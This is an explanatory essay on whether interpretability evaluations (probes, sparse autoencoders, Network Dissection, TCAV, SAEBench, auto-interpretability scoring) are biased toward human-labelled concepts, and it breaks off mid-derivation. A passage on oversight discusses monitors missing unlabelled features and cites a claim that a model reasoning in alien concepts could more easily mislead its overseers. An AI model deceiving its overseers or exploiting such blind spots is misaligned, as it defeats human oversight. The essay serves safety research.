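# Can interpretability evaluation escape the assumption that models share human concepts?

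## What interpretability methods produce and what it means to evaluate them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output by examining what happens inside it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers can observe every number in a network exactly, change any of them, and repeat an experiment perfectly. But they lack an account of what the numbers are doing, because the network's procedure came from training and was not written by a person.

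A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes an activation for each token, which is a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands long). People can't read meaning directly from these numbers, so researchers look for the variables that the network uses them to track, such as whether the text is in French or whether a quotation is still open. Such a variable is a feature if the network represents and uses it, whether or not people have a name for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists posit to explain what they can see. A labelled concept is a property that people chose in advance and marked in a dataset. "French text" might be both, but researchers would have to show that the network represents and uses it.

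Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three criteria, from earlier work by Jacqueline Harding, for saying that an activation represents a property Z. The activation must carry information about Z. The network must use that information in its task. And it must be possible to make the network get Z wrong, by inserting the information where it does not belong. Researchers have a tool that roughly fits each criterion:

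- A **probe** is a simple classifier trained to read a labelled concept from activations. Given a thousand sentences marked as French or not French, it learns a weighting of the activation's numbers that separates the two groups. If it succeeds on new sentences, the information is there, though the network may make no use of it.
- **Ablation** removes a direction from the activation. For a direction $v$ of length one, the researcher replaces $x$ with $x - (x \cdot v)v$ and lets the network carry on. If its French gets worse, the network was using that direction.
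- **Steering** adds a direction instead, replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha v$. If an English prompt now gets a French continuation, the researcher has made the network treat the input as something it is not.

Nothing in the three criteria requires Z to have a name. In practice somebody usually picks Z first and then goes looking for it.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons are the obvious place to look for features. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, most neurons are in blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each of these neurons computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream, the running activation that passes from layer to layer. If each neuron represented only one feature, researchers would only need to list what each neuron represents.

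Early results were discouraging. The best-known neuron, in an image model, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more at nearly right angles. If only a few features are active at once, the small overlaps between their directions cause little interference, and the network gains capacity. But researchers can then no longer read features off individual neurons and have to recover the directions some other way.

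The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most popular attempt to do so. It is a small network, trained separately on another network's activations, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. In the basic version that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) set out in *SAEBench*, it computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

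and training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1 .$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $h$ is a longer list of numbers, one for each dictionary entry. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of $W_D$ are the dictionary's directions, and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. The first term of the objective penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the numbers in $h$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The columns of $W_D$ keep a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking $h$ and lengthening the columns to match. Each dictionary entry is called an SAE latent, and it "fires" on a token when its number in $h$ is above zero.

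That objective contains no human concepts, which is much of the SAE's appeal, but it does rest on a theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that anyone who trains an SAE is committed to the view that features are sparse and that each one lies along a straight line in activation space. Particular designs add further commitments, for instance that a feature is seldom both weakly active and important. If a network instead uses a compositional representation, which stores a thing as a combination of reusable parts rather than giving it a unit of its own, the SAE will still return a list of directions.

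Researchers now dispute whether superposition is the right diagnosis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that MLP neurons gave as sparse a set of features as SAEs did. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread its classic evidence because the old image model's late layers had architectural faults and weak tools made those layers look worse. With later architectural improvements but the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons became easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable.

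How interpretable a neuron seems depends partly on whether one looks at what it adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both. One neuron in a Llama model contributes "John" both for the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, so it looks like a mixture of unrelated concepts only if one ignores its output. Across their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes an intermediate position, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If neurons are the right units to study, researchers can do without some of the SAE's assumptions. They would still have to decide when a neuron counts as understood,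 and "concisely describable" is a standard that depends on human language.

### Why every score is a stand-in

Nobody has a list of the true features of any large model, so researchers can't evaluate a method by comparing what it found with what is there. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit of the standard SAE tests, therefore treats every score on a real language model as a proxy, a measurable quantity that researchers hope will rise and fall with what they care about.

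The only way to check a proxy directly is to build an artificial model whose features are known. Chanin uses one with 16,384 features, each represented by a random direction. Rules determine which features are active together (some can fire only if a "parent" feature fires). Each active feature gets a strength, and the weighted sum of the directions becomes the activation. The SAE trains on these sums without access to the directions. One can then measure how closely its dictionary lines up with the true directions, and whether its latents fire when the matching features do.

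Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations. So an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well, which is the main thing its training rewards, and still miss nearly all the features it was meant to find.

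Success on artificial data would be weaker evidence than failure, because Chanin's artificial activations are sparse sums of straight directions. SAEs assume exactly this structure, but a real network may not have it. Chanin also could not use artificial data to check two of the six audited tests, the two that rely most on human vocabulary. One uses a language model's written description of an SAE latent, and the other uses edits to facts about named things such as cities. Both need concepts expressed in natural language, which the artificial features lack, so researchers cannot validate these tests where the right answer is known.

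### Human concepts in the method and in the test

Human concepts can enter at two points that are easily confused. One is the method itself. Training a probe requires a label, so researchers can't train one to detect French without first deciding to look for French. The same holds for a steering direction that they extract by contrasting honest with dishonest answers. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) list a range of such techniques and conclude that together they oversample concepts people can already name.

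Researchers train an SAE without labels, then use labels to evaluate it. In one common test, sparse probing, the researcher takes a labelled concept such as positive sentiment, finds the few SAE latents that respond most differently to examples with and without the concept, and trains a classifier on those latents alone. The more accurate the classifier, the higher the SAE scores. Another test, auto-interpretability scoring, measures how well a language model can predict when a latent fires from a written description of that latent. A latent that tracked a real feature with no name would get no credit in sparse probing, because no dataset would contain its label, and it would probably do badly on the description test too.

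The test can also shape the method over time. Chanin describes how SAE design advances through small comparisons, with later work building on whichever variant scored best. If variants score higher for matching human labels, then after enough rounds the surviving designs will be those that match them, even though no training objective included labels. This is an inference from how the field works, and nobody has measured the size of the effect, but it suggests that training without labels does not fully keep human concepts from influencing a method.

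### Three meanings of "alien"

When people worry that a model's internals may be alien, they can mean quite different things.

The mildest case is what Pierucci and colleagues call "familiar concepts encoded in unfamiliar coordinates". In Chanin's example, people have the concept "the letter L", but a model might have one feature for capital L, another for lowercase l, and none for the letter in general. Both features are easy to understand, but an SAE that found them correctly would score lower on a sparse probe restricted to a single latent, because neither feature covers the whole human concept.

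A model might also track something that people have no concept for but could learn. One invented example in *Xeno-Interpretability* is a feature that makes distant positions in a text more likely to share some detail of spelling. No one has a word for that, and it seems pointless to track, but one sentence describes it completely. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for this kind of machine concept, which people need to learn.

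The most troubling possibility is that some of a model's content cannot be explained to people at all. Pierucci and colleagues call a distinction with no adequate human counterpart a "xeno-representation". They imagine a feature that draws the model's internal states toward one region for many apparently unrelated inputs, where no known property of meaning or grammar explains which inputs belong. Researchers could locate this feature, switch it on and measure the effects without knowing what it represents. In practice, they also could not tell whether it was impossible to explain or just not yet explained.

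Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "alien concept" only for concepts that are effectively untranslatable, and they hold that interpretability depends on few such concepts mattering to a model's behaviour. The term "alien representation" is broader and covers any feature that matches no concept people already have, whether or not it could be explained to them. The capital and lowercase L features are not alien by that definition, but they are enough to make a label-based test go wrong.

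### The two questions, and why overseers care

Current tests may favour methods that find human-like structure. Interpretability research often finds familiar concepts, such as sentiment, places, refusal and truth. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether this is because models mostly contain such concepts or because researchers mostly search for them. Both are plausible. Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, so they probably share many concepts with us, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. But a search that starts from human labels would return familiar concepts in either case, so the findings alone can't show which explanation is right.

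If the bias exists, a natural way to try to avoid it is label-free evaluation, which scores a method without a list of human concepts. Some authors call this "ontology-agnostic" evaluation, where an ontology is the set of concepts a person or a model uses to divide up the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that evaluation can be fully ontology-agnostic, because every method needs some prior assumption about the form its findings will take, and explanations are ultimately for human readers, whose existing concepts determine what counts as a good explanation. A test without a list of labels might still depend on both that assumption and the reader's concepts.

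How interpretability tools are evaluated matters for oversight because they are already used for some safety work. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had undergone extra training. Safety evaluations generally start from dangers that people can specify, such as deception or power seeking. A monitor built from those concepts could miss a feature outside them that drove a model's actions. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* compares the overseer's position to that of people in 500 AD listening to a modern physicist explain a box of electronics, and adds that a system reasoning in such terms would find it easier to mislead them. Pierucci and colleagues offer only hypothetical examples of such features and are careful not to claim that any recent incident involved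 one. An auditor whose tools had passed only label-based tests would have trouble telling whether a model had no alien features or had some that the tools could not detect.

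## Tests that score a method against human-labelled concepts

Researchers first built label-based tests for image networks, where a person can point to the pixels that a concept covers. Current tests for language models are designed in much the same way, so the early ones help show where such tests rely on human vocabulary.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measures how interpretable the individual units of an image network are. Each unit scans the image with one filter and produces a map of numbers, which are high where the filter responds strongly. Bau and colleagues defined interpretability as alignment with concepts that people understand, so they first needed a list of such concepts.

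Bau and colleagues combined five labelled image collections into one, called Broden. It covers objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. Every concept had to correspond to an English word. They merged synonyms, ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", and dropped any concept with fewer than ten example images. For example, a black pixel in a region that one source collection labels "left front cat leg" gets the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". The colours come from a list of eleven common names. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the project, gives a total of 1,197 concepts.

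The score compares where a unit responds with where people marked a concept. For each unit $k$, the researchers find the threshold $T_k$ that the unit's output exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the Broden images. In an image $x$, the positions above that threshold form a region $M_k(x)$. If $L_c(x)$ is the region marked as concept $c$, the unit's score for that concept is the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area, with both summed over the dataset:

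$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

A unit whose score for "lamp" exceeds 0.04 counts as a lamp detector. If a unit passes for several concepts, it is labelled with the one that scores highest. A layer's interpretability is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector. The cut-off looks low, but Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs gave the same ranking of networks.

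The human label enters through $L_c$. A unit can score only by covering pixels that carry one of the 1,197 labels, and Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it matches an understandable concept that Broden lacks. Their check with human raters gives an idea of how often this happens. It covered the units of a scene-recognition network for which people had agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted Network Dissection's label for 71% of these units and the human-written description for 91%. In the first layer, where units respond to simple colours and textures, the figures were 37% and 82%. So people could describe most of the first-layer units, but Broden often had no suitable word. Another network had a unit that responded to both jets and white ellipsoids, a category that makes visual sense but has no name in English.

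Bau and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates what a network represents from how well its units match words. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, making each new unit a mixture of the old ones. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the rotated network computes the same outputs from the same information. Yet the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This is good evidence that training had aligned the original units with human concepts far better than chance would. It also means that a network can represent the same information and still lose most of its interpretability score.

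That matters when researchers use the score to compare networks. Networks trained on scene names had many object detectors. Networks trained without human labels, for instance to put video frames in order, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. Bau and colleagues concluded that such training is much weaker at producing interpretable concepts. But the count would be low whether the networks represented fewer things or represented things Broden has no word for. Overlap also can't show that a network uses what a unit responds to. Bau and colleagues examined the units' causal role in a 2020 update.

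### TCAV

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which lets the user define a concept by supplying examples instead of relying on a fixed list. To test whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, the user collects photos of striped things and a set of random photos. The user then runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, $v_C$, points from "not striped" towards "striped".

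The next step is to see what that direction does to the output. For a zebra photo $x$ with activation $f(x)$, let $h$ be the network's score for "zebra". The quantity

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

is positive if a small push in the striped direction raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photos for which $S(x)$ is positive. Any collection of images yields some vector, even a random one, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times with different random photos. They reject the concept if its scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

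Kim and colleagues used TCAV to show that stripes mattered when networks classified zebras, and the colour red when they classified fire engines. They also tested concepts such as gender and race, which were not among the networks' output classes. Thirty images from a search engine can be enough to define a concept, so a user can test a hunch for which no dataset exists. But TCAV cannot run until a person has supplied a labelled concept. Kim and colleagues describe interpretation as a translation from the network's space into a space of human concepts, and they accept that the translation may leave parts of the network's space unexplained.

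The result of a test that uses human-labelled concepts depends on the choice of images as well as the choice of concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues analysed one scene-recognition network twice, using two different parts of Broden. Network Dissection gave very different labels to 60 of the 123 neurons they examined. It labelled one neuron "pool table" with the first set of images and "horse" with the second. They also computed TCAV vectors for 32 concepts that both sets contained. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, although the classifiers recognised the concepts reasonably well. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the results differed because the sets contain different mixes of images. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of one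 set and 0.5% of the other.

### Sparse probing and RAVEL

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues brought tests of this kind together for language models and applied eight tests to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. One test measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and another is auto-interpretability scoring. The other six depend on properties that people chose in advance.

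Sparse probing uses 35 yes-or-no questions from five datasets. They ask about a person's profession in a biography, the product and sentiment of an Amazon review, the language of a document, the programming language of some code, and the topic of a news article. For each question, the classifier may use only one, two or five SAE latents. The label determines both which latents the test examines and which answers count as correct. With one latent per question, the test examines at most 35 latents from a dictionary that may have 65,000. The rest could track anything or nothing without changing the score. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this among the suite's limitations, and they describe the concepts with reliable labels as a small subset of those in a language model.

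*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies a stricter test by changing a model's activations to check whether a method can find the part that holds one fact about an entity, separately from other facts about it. Suppose a model completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". The researcher runs it on a sentence about Tokyo, takes the value of the supposed continent feature, and inserts it into the Paris run. If the model now outputs "Asia", the feature affects the continent. The researcher then makes the same swap on "People in Paris speak". If the model still outputs "French", the feature does not affect the language.

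The first result counts towards a score called Cause, the share of swaps that change the target attribute to Tokyo's value. The second counts towards Isolation, the share that leave the other attributes at Paris's values. The overall score is their average:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

Here people chose the types of thing (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations) and the attributes to separate, which for cities are country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent. SAEBench uses a smaller selection and adds another step that needs labels, training a mask on 7,000 examples to decide which SAE latents to swap for each attribute.

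The test assumes that a good method will separate what people separate. Suppose a model stored only that Paris is in France, and derived both the continent and the language from that. A method that correctly found this fact would fail on isolation, because changing it would change both answers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that two attributes may be inseparable in a given model, so that no method could get a perfect score, and that this would itself tell researchers something about the model. RAVEL also has an advantage over Network Dissection, because its score depends on the model's output and a method can't gain points merely by labelling things neatly. Still, the best-scoring method in Huang and colleagues' comparison was one they had trained on the attribute labels.

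### Feature absorption

Some tests look for a specific defect, such as feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one latent for mammals and another for pigs. Both should fire on a sentence about a pig. But training penalises activity, and the SAE can reduce the penalty by having the pig latent also supply the mammal direction and leaving the mammal latent inactive. The mammal latent then represents "mammals except pigs". Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent for "starts with S" that fires on 95% of the right tokens but misses an arbitrary 5%.

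*A is for Absorption* (2024), an earlier paper that Chanin co-wrote, measured the problem with first letters, because a token's spelling settles the right answer. In SAEBench's version, researchers train a probe for each letter on the model's activations and treat the probe's direction $p$ as the true direction for that letter. They find the SAE latent that best predicts the letter. They add further SAE latents as long as each one improves the F1 score (which combines how few false alarms and how few misses there are) by more than 0.03. These are the "main" SAE latents for the letter. For each test token, the researchers then calculate how much of the letter's direction comes from other, "absorbing" entries. With $a_i$ for the activity of SAE latent $i$ and $d_i$ for its dictionary direction, the absorption score is

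$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

It is zero when the main SAE latents account for the letter on their own.

The test relies on human labels both in choosing spelling as the concept and in treating the probe's direction as the standard of truth. The 0.03 rule makes some allowance for models that divide concepts differently. *A is for Absorption* treats a split between capital and lowercase L as not necessarily a problem, and the rule lets both latents count as main. The rule makes no such allowance for a category with arbitrary-looking exceptions, although a concept that humans don't share might look just like that. There is good reason to attribute the exceptions here to the SAE, since its training objective would be expected to produce them. But the score alone can't show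 whether an SAE added exceptions to a regular feature or accurately copied an irregular one. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses the same procedure and counts an SAE latent as representing a letter if its F1 score is above 0.4.

### Removing a concept

If an SAE represents a concept in a few entries used for nothing else, deleting those entries should remove only that concept. Karvonen and colleagues built two tests on this idea.

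Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with biographies of, say, professors and nurses. The researchers train a classifier on a deliberately skewed sample in which every professor is male and every nurse female, so that it picks up on gender as well as profession. They then find the SAE latents most closely tied to gender, set them to zero, and test the classifier on a balanced sample. The score is

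$$\frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where $A_{\text{biased}}$ is the classifier's accuracy before the deletion, $A_{\text{ablated}}$ its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained on the profession directly. If deletion raised accuracy from 60% to 75% and the oracle managed 90%, the SAE would score 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends this to several classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys and dentists. The researchers train a probe for each class and find the SAE latents that matter most to it. Let $D_{ij}$ be the fall in accuracy of the probe for class $j$ after they delete the SAE latents chosen for class $i$. The score is the average fall for the intended class minus the average fall for the others:

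$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j} D_{ij} - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j} D_{ij}$$

In both tests, people decide which concepts should be separate. SCR gives a high score to an SAE that separates "nurse" from "female". But a model trained on stereotyped text might represent "female nurse" as a single concept. An SAE that captured this accurately would score lower, even though anyone auditing the model for bias would want to know about it.

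SAEBench's unlearning test also relies on a boundary drawn by people, between dangerous biology and everything else. Researchers suppress the SAE latents that are active on hazardous biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia, then check whether the model fails questions about hazardous biology while still answering questions on other subjects.

All these tests also depend on the model having the labelled concepts. On Pythia-160M, which is much smaller than the study's main model, the labelled tests gave substantially different patterns, and the SAE design that had done best on SCR lost its advantage. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the small model having weaker representations of things like spelling, professions and demographics. If they are right, the ranking of SAE designs changed because the labels suited one model better than the other.

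### When the score puts the wrong method first

A test based on human labels can rank two methods in the wrong order. Suppose a model has 1,000 features, and people have labels for 200 of them.

| Method | Labelled features found (of 200) | Unlabelled features found (of 800) | All features found | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 120 | 300 (30%) | 0.9 |
| B | 120 | 480 | 600 (60%) | 0.6 |

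The test puts A well ahead, although B recovered twice as many features.

To see where the error comes from, write $p_L$ for the share of labelled features that a method finds, $p_U$ for the share of unlabelled features, and $q$ for the fraction of all features that have labels. The true recovery rate is

$$r = q\,p_L + (1-q)\,p_U .$$

The test reports $p_L$, so its error is

$$p_L - r = (1-q)(p_L - p_U).$$

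A's error is $0.8 \times (0.9 - 0.15) = 0.6$, the gap between its score of 0.9 and its true rate of 0.3. B's error is zero because it finds 60% of each group.

The bias vanishes if the labelled features are a random sample of all the features, because every feature then has the same chance of being labelled, whichever method finds it. The expected value of $p_L$ is then $r$. With 200 random labels, A would score about 0.3 and B about 0.6, typically to within 0.03, and the test would nearly always rank them correctly. It would also rank them correctly if both methods favoured labelled features to the same degree, since the same error would apply to both. It can rank them wrongly when one method favours labelled features more than the other does.

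Real labels are far from a random sample. Broden contains only concepts that have an English word, and SAEBench uses concepts for which somebody had already assembled a dataset. A newer version of sparse probing, called sae-probes, uses 113 datasets where the original used five. This makes the score steadier, but if the new concepts are as easy to name as the old ones, the gap between $p_L$ and $p_U$ does not change. Nobody knows how big that gap is for any real method, because measuring $p_U$ would require a list of the features that nobody has labelled.

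### An audit with known features

Artificial data supplies such a list. The artificial model in Chanin's audit, described earlier, comes from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). It packs 16,384 features into 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features fire far more often than others. About two thirds of all features form trees, imitating how "golden retriever" falls under "dog" and "dog" under "animal", and only one branch below a given parent can be active at a time.

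The audit, from May 2026, checked six SAEBench tests in three ways. In one, Chanin measured repeatability by running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Sparse probing with five SAE latents varied by about 0.3% and RAVEL's overall score by 0.2%. SCR varied by 3 to 6%, and TPP by 16 to 39% when it deleted only a few SAE latents.

Chanin also checked whether scores improve as an SAE trains and whether they tell SAEs apart. For the first check, Chanin trained four very different SAEs and tested each at 28 points during training. With 500 latents deleted, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, as though an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. For the second, Chanin compared four close variants of one design, each trained from three seeds. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants more clearly than chance would: four measures of reconstruction,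 two settings of sae-probes, and RAVEL's overall score.

If most labelled tests can't tell close variants of an SAE apart, then choosing a winner among those variants is nearly random and can't steer design very hard in any direction. The worry that repeated testing steers SAE design towards human concepts would then apply mainly to comparisons between very different designs, or to the few labelled tests precise enough to detect small differences.

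Finally, Chanin checked whether scores follow true quality, using 35 SAEs trained on the artificial data. These covered five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and each SAE had 4,096 dictionary entries. True quality was the average similarity between an SAE's dictionary directions and the real feature directions, under the most favourable one-to-one pairing. Chanin then built artificial versions of three tests. For example, a sparse-probing question would be "is feature 1,347 firing?" instead of "is this text in French?". Since a human concept may correspond to several features, some questions concerned combinations, such as "feature 12 and feature 123, or else feature 1,037".

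The table gives rank correlations between test score and true quality across the 35 SAEs. A value of +1 means the test ranked the SAEs correctly, 0 means its ranking was unrelated to quality, and −1 means its ranking was exactly reversed. The three columns show results for 1, 4 and 16 SAE latents in sparse probing, and for 10, 100 and 500 in the other two tests.

| Test and target | Few SAE latents | More | Most |
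|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single common features | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of common features | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| Sparse probing, single rare features | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of rare features | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR, common features | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. At the standard setting of ten deleted SAE latents, TPP scores were unrelated to true quality. SCR did reasonably well at that setting, with a correlation of +0.65, but it ranked an artificial "perfect" SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. SCR's correlation also ranged from −0.10 to +0.90 when Chanin changed how often or how strongly the artificial features fired.

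Sparse probing performed much better, but its scores saturate. With 16 latents, probes on nearly every SAE reached over 99% accuracy on the single-feature questions, even though the SAEs' true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The good result for sparse probing came from targets with no human meaning, such as feature 1,347, which is a numbered random direction. This suggests that the bias towards human concepts lies in the choice of targets rather than in probing itself, though Chanin does not draw this inference. When the target features are fairly selected, the procedure ranks SAEs in roughly the right order. The rows for rare features also support this. Each SAE had room for only a quarter of the features, and Chanin assumed that it would learn roughly the most common ones. When the same procedure tested the same SAEs on the remaining features, the scores had little or no positive relation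 to quality.

This inference has limits. In two variants of the artificial data, scores on single rare features did follow quality, with correlations of about +0.7. Chanin's explanation is that a probe can sometimes detect a feature through SAE latents that only tend to fire alongside it, so an SAE can score well on a feature it has not isolated. Every artificial feature is also a straight direction, the form a linear probe can detect, so probing might still be biased against other kinds of features, whatever targets people chose.

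Matryoshka SAEs train the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the rest, which encourages general concepts to go there. This could help them on labelled tests if human labels tend to name general categories. Karvonen and colleagues found that they did best on five of the eight SAEBench tests, mostly labelled ones, despite reconstructing activations less well than some rivals. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same pattern on artificial data. Matryoshka SAEs generally recovered the true features best but reconstructed poorly, and this held when the researchers varied the depth of the family trees. Their advantage therefore can't come only from matching human words. It may still depend on the assumption that a model's features form trees, which researchers took from the way human categories work.

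Chanin could not run this last check on RAVEL or auto-interpretability scoring, which need natural-language concepts. RAVEL's excellent repeatability can't substitute for the check, since a test can consistently measure the wrong thing.

### The case for labels

So far the aim has been to recover a model's features in general, but an overseer may want only to detect properties they can name, such as whether the model is deceiving them. It is reasonable to judge a tool for that purpose by whether it finds those properties. Karvonen and colleagues argue that SAEs should face tests of "properties that practitioners actually care about". Kim and colleagues likewise wanted users to be able to ask about concepts such as gender, which matter for fairness whether or not they are the most natural way to describe the network. If the 200 labelled features in the example above were the ones the overseer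 cared about, method A would be the better tool and its score of 0.9 would be the right number to report.

This is a good defence of testing for deception, but the standard tests cover professions, product categories and first letters instead, because those are easy to label. There is no general reason to expect a method that finds "nurse" to also find "is misleading the user". The defence also supports only the claim that a method finds the concepts on the list, not the broader claim that it shows what a model represents.

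The defence creates a further difficulty for SAEs. Someone who knows which property to look for, and has labelled examples of it, can train a probe instead. On artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's probes detected individual features with an average F1 score of 0.97, while the best SAEs reached about 0.88. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of their own tests. An SAE therefore adds little for an overseer who has a complete list of properties and good examples of them. SAEs are attractive mainly because they might find features that nobody had listed, and a labelled test doesn't count those.

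## Tests that rely on descriptions in English

Auto-interpretability scoring can give credit for a feature that nobody listed in advance. A language model writes the description after the SAE has found the feature, so no dataset has to contain the concept. But the concept must fit into a short English description that a second language model can apply.

### How the scoring works

Korznikov and colleagues used a typical version of this test. They picked 200 SAE latents at random and collected up to 15 passages that made each one fire most strongly. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, read those passages and wrote a short description, such as "sentiment terms". The researchers then assembled 100 test passages, 50 that made the latent fire at various strengths and 50 random ones that did not. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini used only the description to predict which of these passages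 would make the latent fire. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives about 0.5.

Other versions change the second step. In "fuzzing", the judge is given a passage with some tokens highlighted and predicts whether the SAE latent fires on them. In "simulation", the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Simulation is the original method but takes much more compute.

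Suppose an SAE latent tracks a real feature that has no short description. The first model writes a vague or wrong description, the second does little better than guess, and the score is close to 0.5. An SAE latent that tracks nothing coherent gets the same score, so researchers can't tell from a low score whether a latent is meaningless or tracks something unfamiliar. Low scores can also have more mundane causes. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out that results depend on how many examples the first model sees, how the researchers word the prompt and how long the description may be.

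A feature that is only partly unfamiliar can cause the opposite error. Suppose an SAE latent fires only on legal contracts that have some further property nobody can put into words. Its description will probably be "legal contracts". The usual procedure tests this description on 50 passages where the latent fires and 50 drawn at random. All the firing passages are contracts, and perhaps one of the random passages is too, so the judge gets 99 out of 100 right and the description scores 0.99. If the 50 non-firing passages were all contracts without the further property, the judge would say yes to every passage and the score would be 0.5. The high score may be worse for an overseer than a low one, because nothing indicates that the description omits the further property.

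### Networks that have learned nothing

A high score might at least seem to show that the network has learned the concept in the description. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three versions that had learned little or nothing:

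- the model as it was before its first training step
- a copy in which they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance
- a copy that kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token when it enters the network) and randomised everything else

They also needed a case that ought to fail, so they replaced the trained model's token embeddings with fresh noise every time, which meant the same word never produced the same vector twice.

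Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on all of these and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and test descriptions for 100 SAE latents from each. Each score was the chance that Llama, using the description, would rank a random firing example above a random non-firing one, where 0.5 is guessing. For the largest Pythia model, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores, and only the fresh-noise case was near 0.5. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored more clearly below the trained ones.

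This is less strange than it sounds, because a random network still responds to its input in a consistent way. If the word "dog" always enters as the same vector, traces of that vector will still be there several random layers later, and an SAE can learn to detect them. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose the input is a sparse mixture

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon ,$$

where $z$ lists a few active ingredients, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. A random layer that multiplies by a matrix $W$ gives

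$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon .$$

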